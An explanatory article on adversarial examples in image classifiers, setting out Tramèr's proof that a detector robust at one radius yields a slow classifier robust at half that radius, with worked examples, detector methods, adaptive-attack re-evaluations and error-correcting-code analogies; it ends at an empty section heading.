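# Detecting adversarial examples and robustly classifying them: how hard one is, given the other

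## What a robust classifier and a robust detector each have to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. One defence is a robust classifier, which still returns the right label after the change. Another is a detector, a classifier that can also reject an input instead of labelling it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector robust to changes of a given size yields a classifier robust to changes half that size, though an impractically slow one. This casts doubt on the view, held by many researchers, that detection is easier because rejecting an input seems to require less than labelling it correctly.

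The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number in the image file would push the network towards error. They then shifted every number in its harmful direction by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. To a person, the altered picture still shows the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

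Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts each number by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum changes by ε × m × n. This change grows with n, and a photograph contains many thousands of numbers.

Newer models have the same weakness. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, slightly altered images to make GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe things that the originals did not show. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day".

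### Distance and radius

A metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two inputs, defines what "slightly" means. Only identical inputs are at distance zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and the distance between two inputs is never more than the total distance through a third. Tramèr's proofs depend on this last property, the triangle inequality. The radius ε is the farthest the attacker may move an input.

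A colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used distances between images on that scale. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.

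Much of the evidence in this field comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is 4/255.

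An ℓ2 radius instead limits the combined change across all values. The common choice for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker move one value across half its range or move all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each. Moving every value by the full 8 steps would produce an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so radii in different metrics can't be compared by their numbers alone.

The natural metric for strings of bits is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The strings 0000 and 0110 are at distance 2. An attacker with radius 2 may flip any two bits.

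None of these metrics matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and decline to pick a best one. Rando and colleagues treat resistance within such a radius as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a model that passes may still fail against a rotation or a sticker. The radius does, however, provide a precise test for comparing two defences.

### Three kinds of risk

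Tramèr defines three error rates for inputs x with correct labels y, where each pair (x, y) is drawn at random from some distribution of examples. The function f is the model, d is any metric, and x̂ ("x-hat") is a point to which the attacker might move x. The symbol ⊥ stands for rejection. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E[...] is the average over random draws of (x, y).

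The risk is the plain error rate on inputs that nobody has touched:

R(f) = E[ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

Clean accuracy is one minus the risk. A detector that rejects an untouched input makes an error here, because ⊥ is not the correct label.

The robust risk applies to a classifier and takes the worst case within the radius:

R_adv(f, ε) = E[ max over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } ]

The maximum is 1 if the classifier mislabels any point within distance ε of x. So x counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels all points within that distance correctly, including x itself.

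The robust risk with detection changes what counts as a failure:

R_adv-det(f, ε) = E[ max over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ } ]

A detector succeeds on an input if it labels the untouched version correctly, without rejecting it, and either correctly labels or rejects every other point within the radius.

The condition on f(x) rules out a trivial solution, a detector that rejects every input. Such a detector never gives a wrong label, so it would be perfect if the definition constrained only f(x̂). But because it rejects untouched inputs too, f(x) ≠ y always holds, which makes its robust risk with detection 1 and its robust accuracy with detection 0.

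A classifier is a detector that never rejects an input, and for such a detector the second and third definitions give the same number. Any robust classifier is therefore also a detector that is robust at the same radius. Under these definitions, robust detection cannot be harder than robust classification, and the dispute is over how much easier it is.

Selective classification, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes it, scores rejection differently. It measures a model's coverage, which is the share of inputs the model labels, and its accuracy on those inputs alone. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) applies this approach to attacked inputs, with a training method that aims for few errors among accepted inputs at a chosen coverage. A model that labels 60% of untouched inputs, all correctly, and rejects the rest has 100% accuracy at 60% coverage, but its clean accuracy under Tramèr's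 rule is 60%. Both ways of scoring are valid, but a result measured one way is not evidence for a claim about the other measure.

### Five images scored by hand

Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10 faces five test images, and that somebody knows its output at every point within the radius of each.

| True label | Output on the clean image | Outputs elsewhere within the radius | Clean | Robust | Robust with detection |
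|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | always cat | yes | yes | yes |
| Ship | ship | mostly ship, some rejections | yes | no | yes |
| Truck | truck | nearly all rejections, otherwise truck | yes | no | yes |
| Frog | frog | nearly all rejections, but bird at one point | yes | no | no |
| Horse | rejection | mostly horse, some rejections | no | no | no |

The clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The robust accuracy, which gives no credit for rejection, is 1 out of 5, or 20%. The robust accuracy with detection is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

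The frog and the horse show how strict the third measure is. The detector catches almost every altered version of the frog, but it fails because an attacker needs only the one it misses. It never gives a wrong label on the horse, but it still fails because it rejects an unaltered input. The ship and the truck score the same, although the detector rejects far more of the truck's neighbours.

In practice nobody has the complete fourth column of that table. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for a failure, and report the share of inputs on which it finds none. As Carlini and Wagner point out, this gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives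 a useless one. Defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on it every time. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no point within the radius succeeds as an attack, but such proofs are much harder to obtain.

Robust accuracy, measured with strong attacks, is well below clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 98 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On average, they correctly label 87.49% of clean images and 53.44% of images under a standard set of four attacks. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. The best classifier trained without regard to attacks has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so robustness also comes with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

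### Data, training time and running time

The sample complexity of a learning method is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. The method's computational complexity is how long it takes to run. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, for example, as the square or cube of that size.

A learning method can need little data but take far too long to run. Suppose the correct rule for labelling some inputs is one of 2^100 candidates. By a standard result in learning theory, about 7,400 random labelled examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any candidate which fits them all has an error of at most 1%. But a learner that checks a billion candidates per second, one at a time, could need about 40 trillion years to find one that fits. Many classical theorems about learning cover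 only the number of examples needed, not the computing time, so a good classifier that is learnable according to such a theorem may be impossible to find in practice.

Training time is the time it takes to produce the model, which usually happens once. Inference time is the time it takes to run the finished model on one input, and the user spends it again on every new input.

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way of making a classifier robust. It generates adversarial examples against the model during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on one kind of adversarial example from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training takes longer, but the resulting network runs as fast as one of the same size trained without adversarial examples.

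A defence could also leave training unchanged and do more computation at inference, for example by searching the neighbourhood of each image before answering. Tramèr's constructions add such a search to a trained model without retraining it, so they need no additional data. If the search had to be exhaustive, however, on CIFAR-10 it would have to cover a space of the size computed above for every image.

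Tramèr compares two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Defence B is a detector with a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. Specialists would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that radius at the time. The second is harder to judge, since B may reject inputs but has to withstand changes twice as large. With unlimited time at inference, the two claims are equivalent. This raises the question of how much being allowed to reject inputs helps, and whether the answer depends on how much computation is allowed.

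## The case that detecting is the easier task

Researchers turned to detection in about 2017, after most attempts to build robust classifiers had failed. Refusing an input looked easier than labelling it. Given an altered photograph of a ship, a CIFAR-10 classifier has to pick the correct label out of ten, while a detector only has to flag the photograph as altered, whatever it originally showed. The definitions also support this view, since every robust classifier counts as a robust detector at the same radius.

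There was also reason to think that attacks leave statistical traces. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that real photographs lie on a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of possible images. Moving along this surface changes what a picture shows, for example by gradually turning one digit into another. An adversarial change doesn't change what the picture shows, so it should push the image off the surface, where a detector can look for it.

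Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add that an attack tailors its change to one image, which should make the change fragile. They found that an altered image was, on average, only 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. Random noise should therefore tend to push the network's output back towards the original label, and they found that it does, though usually not far enough to restore that label.

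Moreover, an alarm is enough in many uses. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects a manipulated input. The operator of an online service could block the customer who sent it. They also point out that attackers often need many attempts, for example to find a version of a malicious program that gets past a filter, and that a detector may catch some of the failed ones. Their own detector flagged 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10. If such alarms were independent, ten failed attempts would set off at least one 92% of the time. But the detector also flagged about 5% of ordinary images, so about 40% of honest customers who sent ten images would set off an alarm too. Anyone who can trigger the alarm on purpose can also keep sending the drone back to its base.

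Finally, most detectors work alongside an existing network, so using one doesn't require retraining the network or giving up much accuracy on clean images. Roth and colleagues' method lowered one network's clean accuracy only from 96.2% to 96.0%.

### How the main kinds of detector work

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, compares a network's outputs before and after simplifying the image. Simplifying can mean storing each colour with fewer bits, so that similar shades become identical; replacing each pixel with the median of its immediate neighbourhood; or averaging similar patches from different parts of the image. These steps hardly affect what an ordinary picture shows, but they may wipe out a finely tuned change.

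The network outputs a probability for each class. For each simplified version of the image, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It rejects the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold, which was about 1.14 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the network gives an image 90% for cat and 10% for dog, but gives one simplified version 20% for cat and 80% for dog. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the detector would reject the image.

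Xu and colleagues calibrated their detector's thresholds on legitimate images so that it would flag no more than 5% of them. Across eleven attacks, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It did worst against one of the oldest attacks, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, catching only 21% of those examples on CIFAR-10.

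Other detectors use the network's internal features. The last hidden layer, just before the output, turns each image into a list of numbers, and images of the same class tend to have similar lists. Feinman and colleagues measure how densely the training images surround a new image x in this feature space. If the network assigns x to class t, they compute

K(x) = sum over all training images xᵢ of class t of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

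Here φ(x) is the list of features, ‖...‖ is straight-line distance, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If the network labels an altered image of a ship as a truck, few real truck images should be near it in feature space. K(x) is then low, and the detector rejects the image.

This test fails if the altered ship lands close to the trucks. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second signal, based on dropout. They ran the network 50 times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and measured how much the outputs varied. On MNIST, a detector combining both signals reached a ROC-AUC of 92.6%, which is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image. The harmless images included some with random noise, so the detector was not just reacting to any disturbance.

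Roth and colleagues add noise to the image instead of the network. They work with the network's raw class scores, before it converts them into probabilities. Let f_y(x) be the score of the predicted class y, and f_z(x) the score of some other class z. For random noise η, they calculate

g(x) = average over η of [ (f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)) − (f_z(x) − f_y(x)) ]

This is the average amount by which noise raises the score of class z relative to class y. It should be small for an ordinary image, but if an attack has made the network label a ship as a truck, noise should raise the score of "ship" relative to "truck". The detector compares every other class with the predicted one in this way, adjusts for how much each pair of classes normally varies, and rejects the image if any result exceeds its threshold. The class with the largest excess is also a good guess at the original label. On CIFAR-10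 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the test caught 99.1% of attacked images and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. A version that relabelled images instead of rejecting them correctly classified 92.7% of the attacked images.

A generative classifier scores how well each possible label accounts for the image, so an image that fits no label well should stand out. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built a detector on this principle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs how it works from its source code. For each class, the model turns the image into several short random codes and tries to recover both the image and the label from each code. The class's score depends on how well this works and how plausible the codes are. The detector then converts the scores into probabilities, compares them with the average for training images of the same class,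 and rejects the image if they differ too much. On CIFAR-10, the model uses features from a conventional network instead of pixels.

### What re-evaluation found

All these detection rates come from attacks that did not take the detector into account. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it, and must try again whenever they modify the defence.

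In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that was not aimed at any detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each detector and defeated all ten, five of which had added no robustness.

One of the ten was a second neural network that Metzen and colleagues had trained to recognise attacks using the inner layers of the first. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of clean images. The tailored attack evaded it completely, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

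The study also weakened the argument from statistical traces. On CIFAR-10, 80% of altered images had a higher density score than their originals, the opposite of what Feinman and colleagues' reasoning predicts. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed another trace, a difference between clean and adversarial digits that appears when a standard statistical method splits the images into components. Carlini and Wagner found that this difference came from the blank border around MNIST digits. Border pixels are nearly always exactly zero in clean images, but typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

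Feinman and colleagues' dropout signal held up best. On MNIST it caught 96% of simple attacks and 75% of stronger ones, but 98% of tailored attacks succeeded. To evade it on CIFAR-10, the tailored attack had to change images about five times as much as before, by an average ℓ2 distance of 1.1. That is more than twice the common radius of 0.5, so the detector gave some protection against attacks limited to that radius, although the larger changes were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

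Feature squeezing was not among the ten. Xu and colleagues tested it themselves on MNIST against an adaptive attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. The attack succeeded on at most 1% of images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger attacks easily get past the combined detector with very little visible distortion.

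By 2020 designers ran adaptive tests on nearly all new defences, compared with almost none in 2017. Still, Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they studied, which came from leading conferences and included several detectors. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

In Roth and colleagues' own adaptive test, their detector still caught 71.4% of attacks, down from 99.1%. Tramèr and colleagues' attack then fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of the altered images, though it flags some clean ones. Their attack on Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier also succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues' detector combines a noise test with a check on how easily further changes alter the label. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and it detected none of the attacks.

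Only the detector by Yin and colleagues kept a meaningful part of its robustness. It uses a separate network for each class, trained on adversarial examples to reject images that do not belong to that class. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, one version's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and another's from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could push these figures much lower. Even the better version was less robust than an ordinary classifier with adversarial training.

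These failures do not prove that detection is hard. Most of the thirteen defences were classifiers that never reject anything, and they did no better than the detectors. The results are strong evidence against the statistical traces proposed so far, but they leave open whether some other detector could exploit the fact that refusing an input requires less than labelling it.

### Why the early tests looked so good

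Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image unusually close to the boundary between two classes. Others continue until the network is abnormally confident in the wrong label. A detector can use these traits to do very well against the attacks that produce them. Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that such a detector will catch all adversarial examples. They argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

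The gap between a detector's detection rate and its robust accuracy with detection can be large. Suppose an attack produces one altered version of each of 1,000 photographs, and a detector catches 990 of them. The 99% detection rate covers only the one point near each photograph that the attack produced. Robust accuracy with detection measures the worst case, so it is 0% if every photograph has another nearby point that the detector accepts and mislabels.

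Testing a detector against more attacks can add little, because many attacks are close variants of each other and a detector that stops one will probably stop the rest. Averages can also hide weaknesses. If two attacks each evade a detector on 10% of images, but on different images, a results table will show a detection rate of 90% for both. An attacker who tries both will succeed on 20% of the images. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack on it.

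An adaptive test is much more informative, but it can still miss a weakness, as Roth and colleagues' 71.4% shows. Readers therefore need something to compare a new claim with. For classifiers, this is adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly. In the form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, a multi-step attack targets the latest version of the network at every training step, so a defence against old adversarial examples is not enough.

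Tramèr describes adversarial training as the only defence to have held up over time among those without a mathematical guarantee. Its results have stayed fairly stable under new attacks, so specialists know roughly what a good classifier can achieve.

Detectors had no such baseline, partly because one after another failed. Their designers also reported results that are hard to compare, such as detection rates at different false alarm rates, or ROC-AUC scores. Standard automated attacks make classifiers easy to compare, but they often have to be modified to work on detectors. For seven of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner tested, the designers had not released their code.

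New detectors were therefore often measured against old ones. Roth and colleagues compared their detection rate of 99% with 55% for feature squeezing against the same type of attack, and their 71.4% in the adaptive test with 2% for the dropout detector. Both looked like great advances. The team also compared its accuracy of 92.7% under attack with the 55.2% that adversarial training achieved on a network of the same design. But a large gap is expected if detection really is easier, so this comparison could not reveal that something was wrong. To judge such a claim, one would need to know how robust a classifier the detector corresponds to, which Tramèr's proof provides.

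## A detector at one radius gives a classifier at half of it

Theorem 4 of Tramèr's paper makes it possible to compare a detector with a classifier. Let d be any metric, and suppose that a detector f_det has

R(f_det) = α and R_adv-det(f_det, ε) = β

Then there is an explicit way to build a classifier f_clf with

R(f_clf) ≤ α and R_adv(f_clf, ε/2) ≤ β

The conversion halves the radius without raising either error rate. It would turn Defence B, the hypothetical detector from the first section, into a classifier at least as robust as Defence A.

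The constructed classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and does the following:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for it.
3. If there is no such input, the classifier outputs a random label.

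Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a ship and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then tries slightly different versions of the altered photograph until the detector accepts one, and copies that version's label. The classifier can't tell whether that version is the original photograph or another image close to it, but it doesn't need to know.

### Why the copied label is correct

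Suppose the detector succeeds at radius ε on a clean image x with correct label y, meaning that it accepts x and gives no wrong label to any input within ε of x. An attacker then moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. The constructed classifier could go wrong in three ways.

If the detector accepts x̂, it gives the correct label, because x̂ is within ε/2 of x and the detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x.

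The detector might reject x̂, and the search might then find an accepted image x′ with a wrong label. The triangle inequality rules this out:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of the clean image, and the detector's label for it must be y. The same holds for every accepted image the search could find, so the classifier can stop at the first one.

Finally, the search is sure to find an input the detector accepts, so the classifier doesn't have to guess. The clean image is one such input, since it is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

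The classifier is therefore correct at every point within ε/2 of x. This argument applies to each image separately, so the classifier can fail at radius ε/2 only on images where the detector fails at radius ε. Averaging over all images gives the bound β. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, because it gives the same label whenever the detector labels one, and a rejection already counts as an error for the detector.

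Suppose one colour value in a clean CIFAR-10 image is 100 and ε is eight steps. The attacker can move the value to anything from 96 to 104. If the attacker chooses 104, the search covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays within the 92 to 108 that the detector can handle. The same is true of all 3,072 values at once.

In the earlier example of five images scored by hand, the detector succeeded on the cat, the ship and the truck. The constructed classifier is therefore correct on these three throughout half the radius, so its robust accuracy there is at least 60%. It may also be correct on the other two. The detector failed on the horse only because it rejected the clean photograph. Every image it accepts near the horse is labelled "horse", so the classifier will get the horse right as long as each search finds an accepted image. It is more likely to get the frog wrong,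 since a search might reach the one image labelled "bird" before a correctly labelled one.

The proof depends on the detector accepting clean images, which a high detection rate does not ensure. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a detector that catches at least 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On a network with ordinary training, however, it also rejects 93.6% of clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most 6.4%, and Theorem 4 guarantees almost nothing about the resulting classifier. When the underlying network is adversarially trained, the detector rejects 32.2% of clean images, which raises the upper bound to 67.8%.

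### Why the radius halves

Suppose the attacker can move an image by up to r, and the search covers a radius of s. The search is sure to reach the clean image only if s is at least r. It is sure to stay within ε of the clean image only if r + s is at most ε. Both conditions can hold only if r is at most ε/2. If r is smaller than ε/2, a range of search radii satisfies both. For example, when ε is 8/255 and r is 3/255, s can be anything from 3/255 to 5/255.

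No construction can achieve more than half the detector's radius in general. Suppose a task has only two clean inputs, the number 0 with label A and the number 1 with label B. A detector that accepts exactly these two numbers is robust at every radius below 1, because turning one into the other takes a change of 1. But a classifier has to give 0.5 a single label, and 0.5 is at distance 0.5 from both inputs, so no classifier can be robust on both at a radius of 0.5 or more.

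### Error-correcting codes

Engineers met the same problem when sending messages over noisy lines. A simple remedy is to send every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. These two valid strings are the codewords of the three-bit repetition code. A receiver that only needs to detect errors accepts the codewords and rejects the other six strings. It is a detector with radius 2 in Hamming distance, since flipping one or two bits never turns one codeword into the other.

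Theorem 4 turns this detector into a classifier with radius 1. When a string is not a codeword, the classifier searches all strings that differ from it in one bit.

| Received string | Flips from 000 | Flips from 111 | Detector | Constructed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | rejects | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | rejects | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | rejects | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | rejects | 1 |
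| 101 | 2 | 1 | rejects | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | rejects | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For 010, the search tries 110, 000 and 011. The detector accepts only 000, so the classifier outputs 0. In every row, the classifier outputs the majority vote of the three bits.

The classifier corrects any single flip but not two. If the sender transmits 000 and the line flips the last two bits, the receiver gets 011. The detector correctly rejects this string, but the classifier wrongly outputs 1 because 111 is one flip away.

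A code's minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions at which two different codewords differ. The code detects up to d − 1 errors, because errors go unnoticed only if they turn one codeword into another, which takes at least d flips.

To correct errors, the receiver can choose the codeword nearest to the received string, a method called minimum distance decoding. Suppose t flips turn the codeword c into the string y. The receiver can go wrong only if another codeword c′ is also within t flips of y. By the triangle inequality, c and c′ would then differ in at most 2t positions, which is impossible if 2t is less than d. The code therefore corrects up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. A code with minimum distance 5 detects four errors and corrects two. With minimum distance 4 it detects three and corrects one, and with minimum distance 2 it detects one and corrects none.

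Tramèr compares his construction to minimum distance decoding, with clean images as the codewords and adversarial examples as the noisy messages. Unlike a receiver, which has a list of the codewords, the constructed classifier has no list of all clean images, so it relies on the detector to accept or reject nearby images. It also doesn't have to recover the original image, since any nearby image that the detector accepts has the same label.

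The analogy also suggests a variant that doesn't require knowing the radius, in which the classifier always picks the accepted image nearest to x̂. That image is at most as far from x̂ as the clean image is, so the same proof works for any attack of up to ε/2.

Coding theory also has metrics that avoid the factor of two between detection and correction. Firer (2019) points out in *Alternative Metrics* that a code with minimum distance d detects d − 1 errors in any metric, but that the minimum distance does not always determine how many it can correct. Suppose the distance between two strings is the position of the last symbol at which they differ. This distance is never more than the larger of the two strings' distances to a third, whereas the ordinary triangle inequality only limits it to their sum. Under this metric, a code can correct every error that it can detect. In the proof of Theorem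 4, the attack and the search could then both cover the full radius ε without leaving the region where the detector is reliable. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and Hamming distances do not satisfy the stronger inequality, so the factor of two remains for them.

### What the search costs

For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the search covers a radius of 4/255. Each of the 3,072 values then has up to nine settings, instead of the 17 at the full radius. The number of images to try is therefore up to

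9^3072 ≈ 10^2931

A computer that ran the detector on a billion billion images per second would need about 10^2906 years to try them all. Pixel values close to 0 or 255 have fewer possible settings, but this makes little practical difference.

If the detector accepts an image, the classifier doesn't have to search and is exactly as fast as the detector. Otherwise, it can stop searching at the first nearby image the detector accepts. But it may have to try nearly all the nearby images before finding one, and only an exhaustive search can show that the detector accepts none of them.

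One could search for an accepted image with the methods that attackers use, which follow the network's gradients. On an image where the detector succeeds, any accepted image within ε/2 has the correct label, so this fast search can go wrong only by finding nothing. An attacker would therefore look for altered images from which the search gets stuck. Tramèr notes that for a neural network, finding an accepted image is a non-convex optimisation problem, so a search that improves at every step can end at a point that is better than its surroundings but still not accepted. He describes such problems as intractable, and doubts that his approach can lead to an efficient reduction. Zhang and colleagues likewise call the construction "too expensive for deployment". For some artificial tasks, there are reasons to believe that no fast method exists.

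Everything except the running time carries over from the detector to the classifier, including the clean accuracy and the sample complexity. The construction treats the trained detector as a black box, using only its outputs on chosen inputs. The detector can therefore be a neural network, a statistical test or a combination of the two, and the construction works for any number of classes. Tramèr assumes that the detector is deterministic, but says that the result extends easily to randomised ones.

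Theorem 4 therefore does more than prove that a robust classifier exists, which few people doubt because human vision is already an example. Anyone with a robust detector could write the program for the classifier, but it would take too long to run.

### Patches

The theorem applies to any metric, but some attacks have no obvious metric. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region however they like, for example by putting a printed sticker on a road sign. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric, and he leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

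For example, changing a 5-by-5 pixel square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and then another in the bottom right corner, violates the triangle inequality. Each change is a patch of 25 pixels, so under the inequality the two together would have to fit in a patch of at most 50. But the smallest square patch containing both is the whole image, which has 1,024 pixels.

Detecting patches of one size therefore does not guarantee correct classification under patches half as wide. Suppose two clean images with different labels are identical except for these two corner squares. A detector that accepts only these two images will catch every change that fits within a single patch of 10 by 10 pixels, since no such patch reaches both corners. Copying one corner square from the second image into the first gives an image that differs from each original by a single 5-by-5 patch, so no classifier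 can label it correctly in both cases.

Halving the number of patches does work. Suppose a detector is robust against any two patches of a given size, and an attacker adds one patch to a clean image x to produce x̂. The constructed classifier searches all images that differ from x̂ only within one patch. Three facts then replace the triangle inequality:

- The clean image is among those searched, because restoring the original pixels changes only the region under the attacker's patch.
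- The detector accepts the clean image, so the search cannot come back empty.
- Every other image in the search differs from the clean one by at most two patches, the attacker's and the searcher's. If the detector accepts it, the label is correct.

A detector that is robust against two patches can therefore be turned into a classifier that is robust against one, but the classifier again requires a very long search. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions and can be filled in 256^75 ways at each, which gives about 3 × 10^183 candidates.

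The same result follows from Theorem 4 if we measure distance in patches instead of pixels. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of patches that together cover every pixel at which they differ. This distance is a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the patches that cover the changes from x to x̂, together with those that cover the changes from x̂ to x′, cover every pixel at which x and x′ differ. Theorem 4 then applies with ε = 2 for the detector and ε/2 = 1 for the classifier.

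Coding theorists have used such distances for decades. Firer traces the general form to a 1973 paper by Gabidulin, and *Combinatorial metrics* (2017) confirms that it satisfies the axioms of a metric. One early use was for burst errors, which damage several neighbouring symbols at once, as a scratch on a disc might. Firer reports that a code can correct any single burst exactly when its codewords are at least 3 apart under the corresponding distance. By the rule for detection, such a code also detects any two bursts. Other versions of the distance handle rectangular bursts in two-dimensional arrays, which closely resemble patches on an image.

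### Attacks without a metric

The argument doesn't need a distance at all. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, write U(x) for the set of inputs into which an attacker may turn x, and U⁻¹(z) for the set of inputs that an attacker could have turned into z. They then define

U⁻¹(U)(x) = all inputs that share at least one possible altered version with x

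They use this larger set for a learning method that sees the unlabelled test inputs in advance, but Theorem 4 requires the same set. If the classifier receives x̂ and searches U⁻¹(x̂), the search includes the clean input and only other inputs that can also be altered to x̂. A detector that is robust on U⁻¹(U)(x) therefore yields a classifier that is robust on U(x), provided the attacker is also allowed to leave an input unchanged.

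For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, U⁻¹(U)(x) is the region with double the radius, and for patches it is the set of images with up to two patches. The second step undoes an attack, which can differ from making another one. Suppose an attacker can brighten each pixel by up to four levels but can't darken any. Two attacks in a row could brighten a pixel by eight levels, but the search undoes an attack, so it only darkens pixels. The images it reaches differ from the clean one by at most four levels in either direction, and the detector has to be robust to those changes.

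Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) come close to stating the two-patch condition in *Two Heads are Better than One*. They write U² for two successive perturbations, and extend Tramèr's reverse construction, which turns a classifier into a detector, to sets of this kind. Their main theorem assumes that U equals U⁻¹, meaning that an attacker can undo any permitted change with another. Patches satisfy this assumption, but the paper's experiments use small ℓ∞ changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

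### A search that is short enough to run

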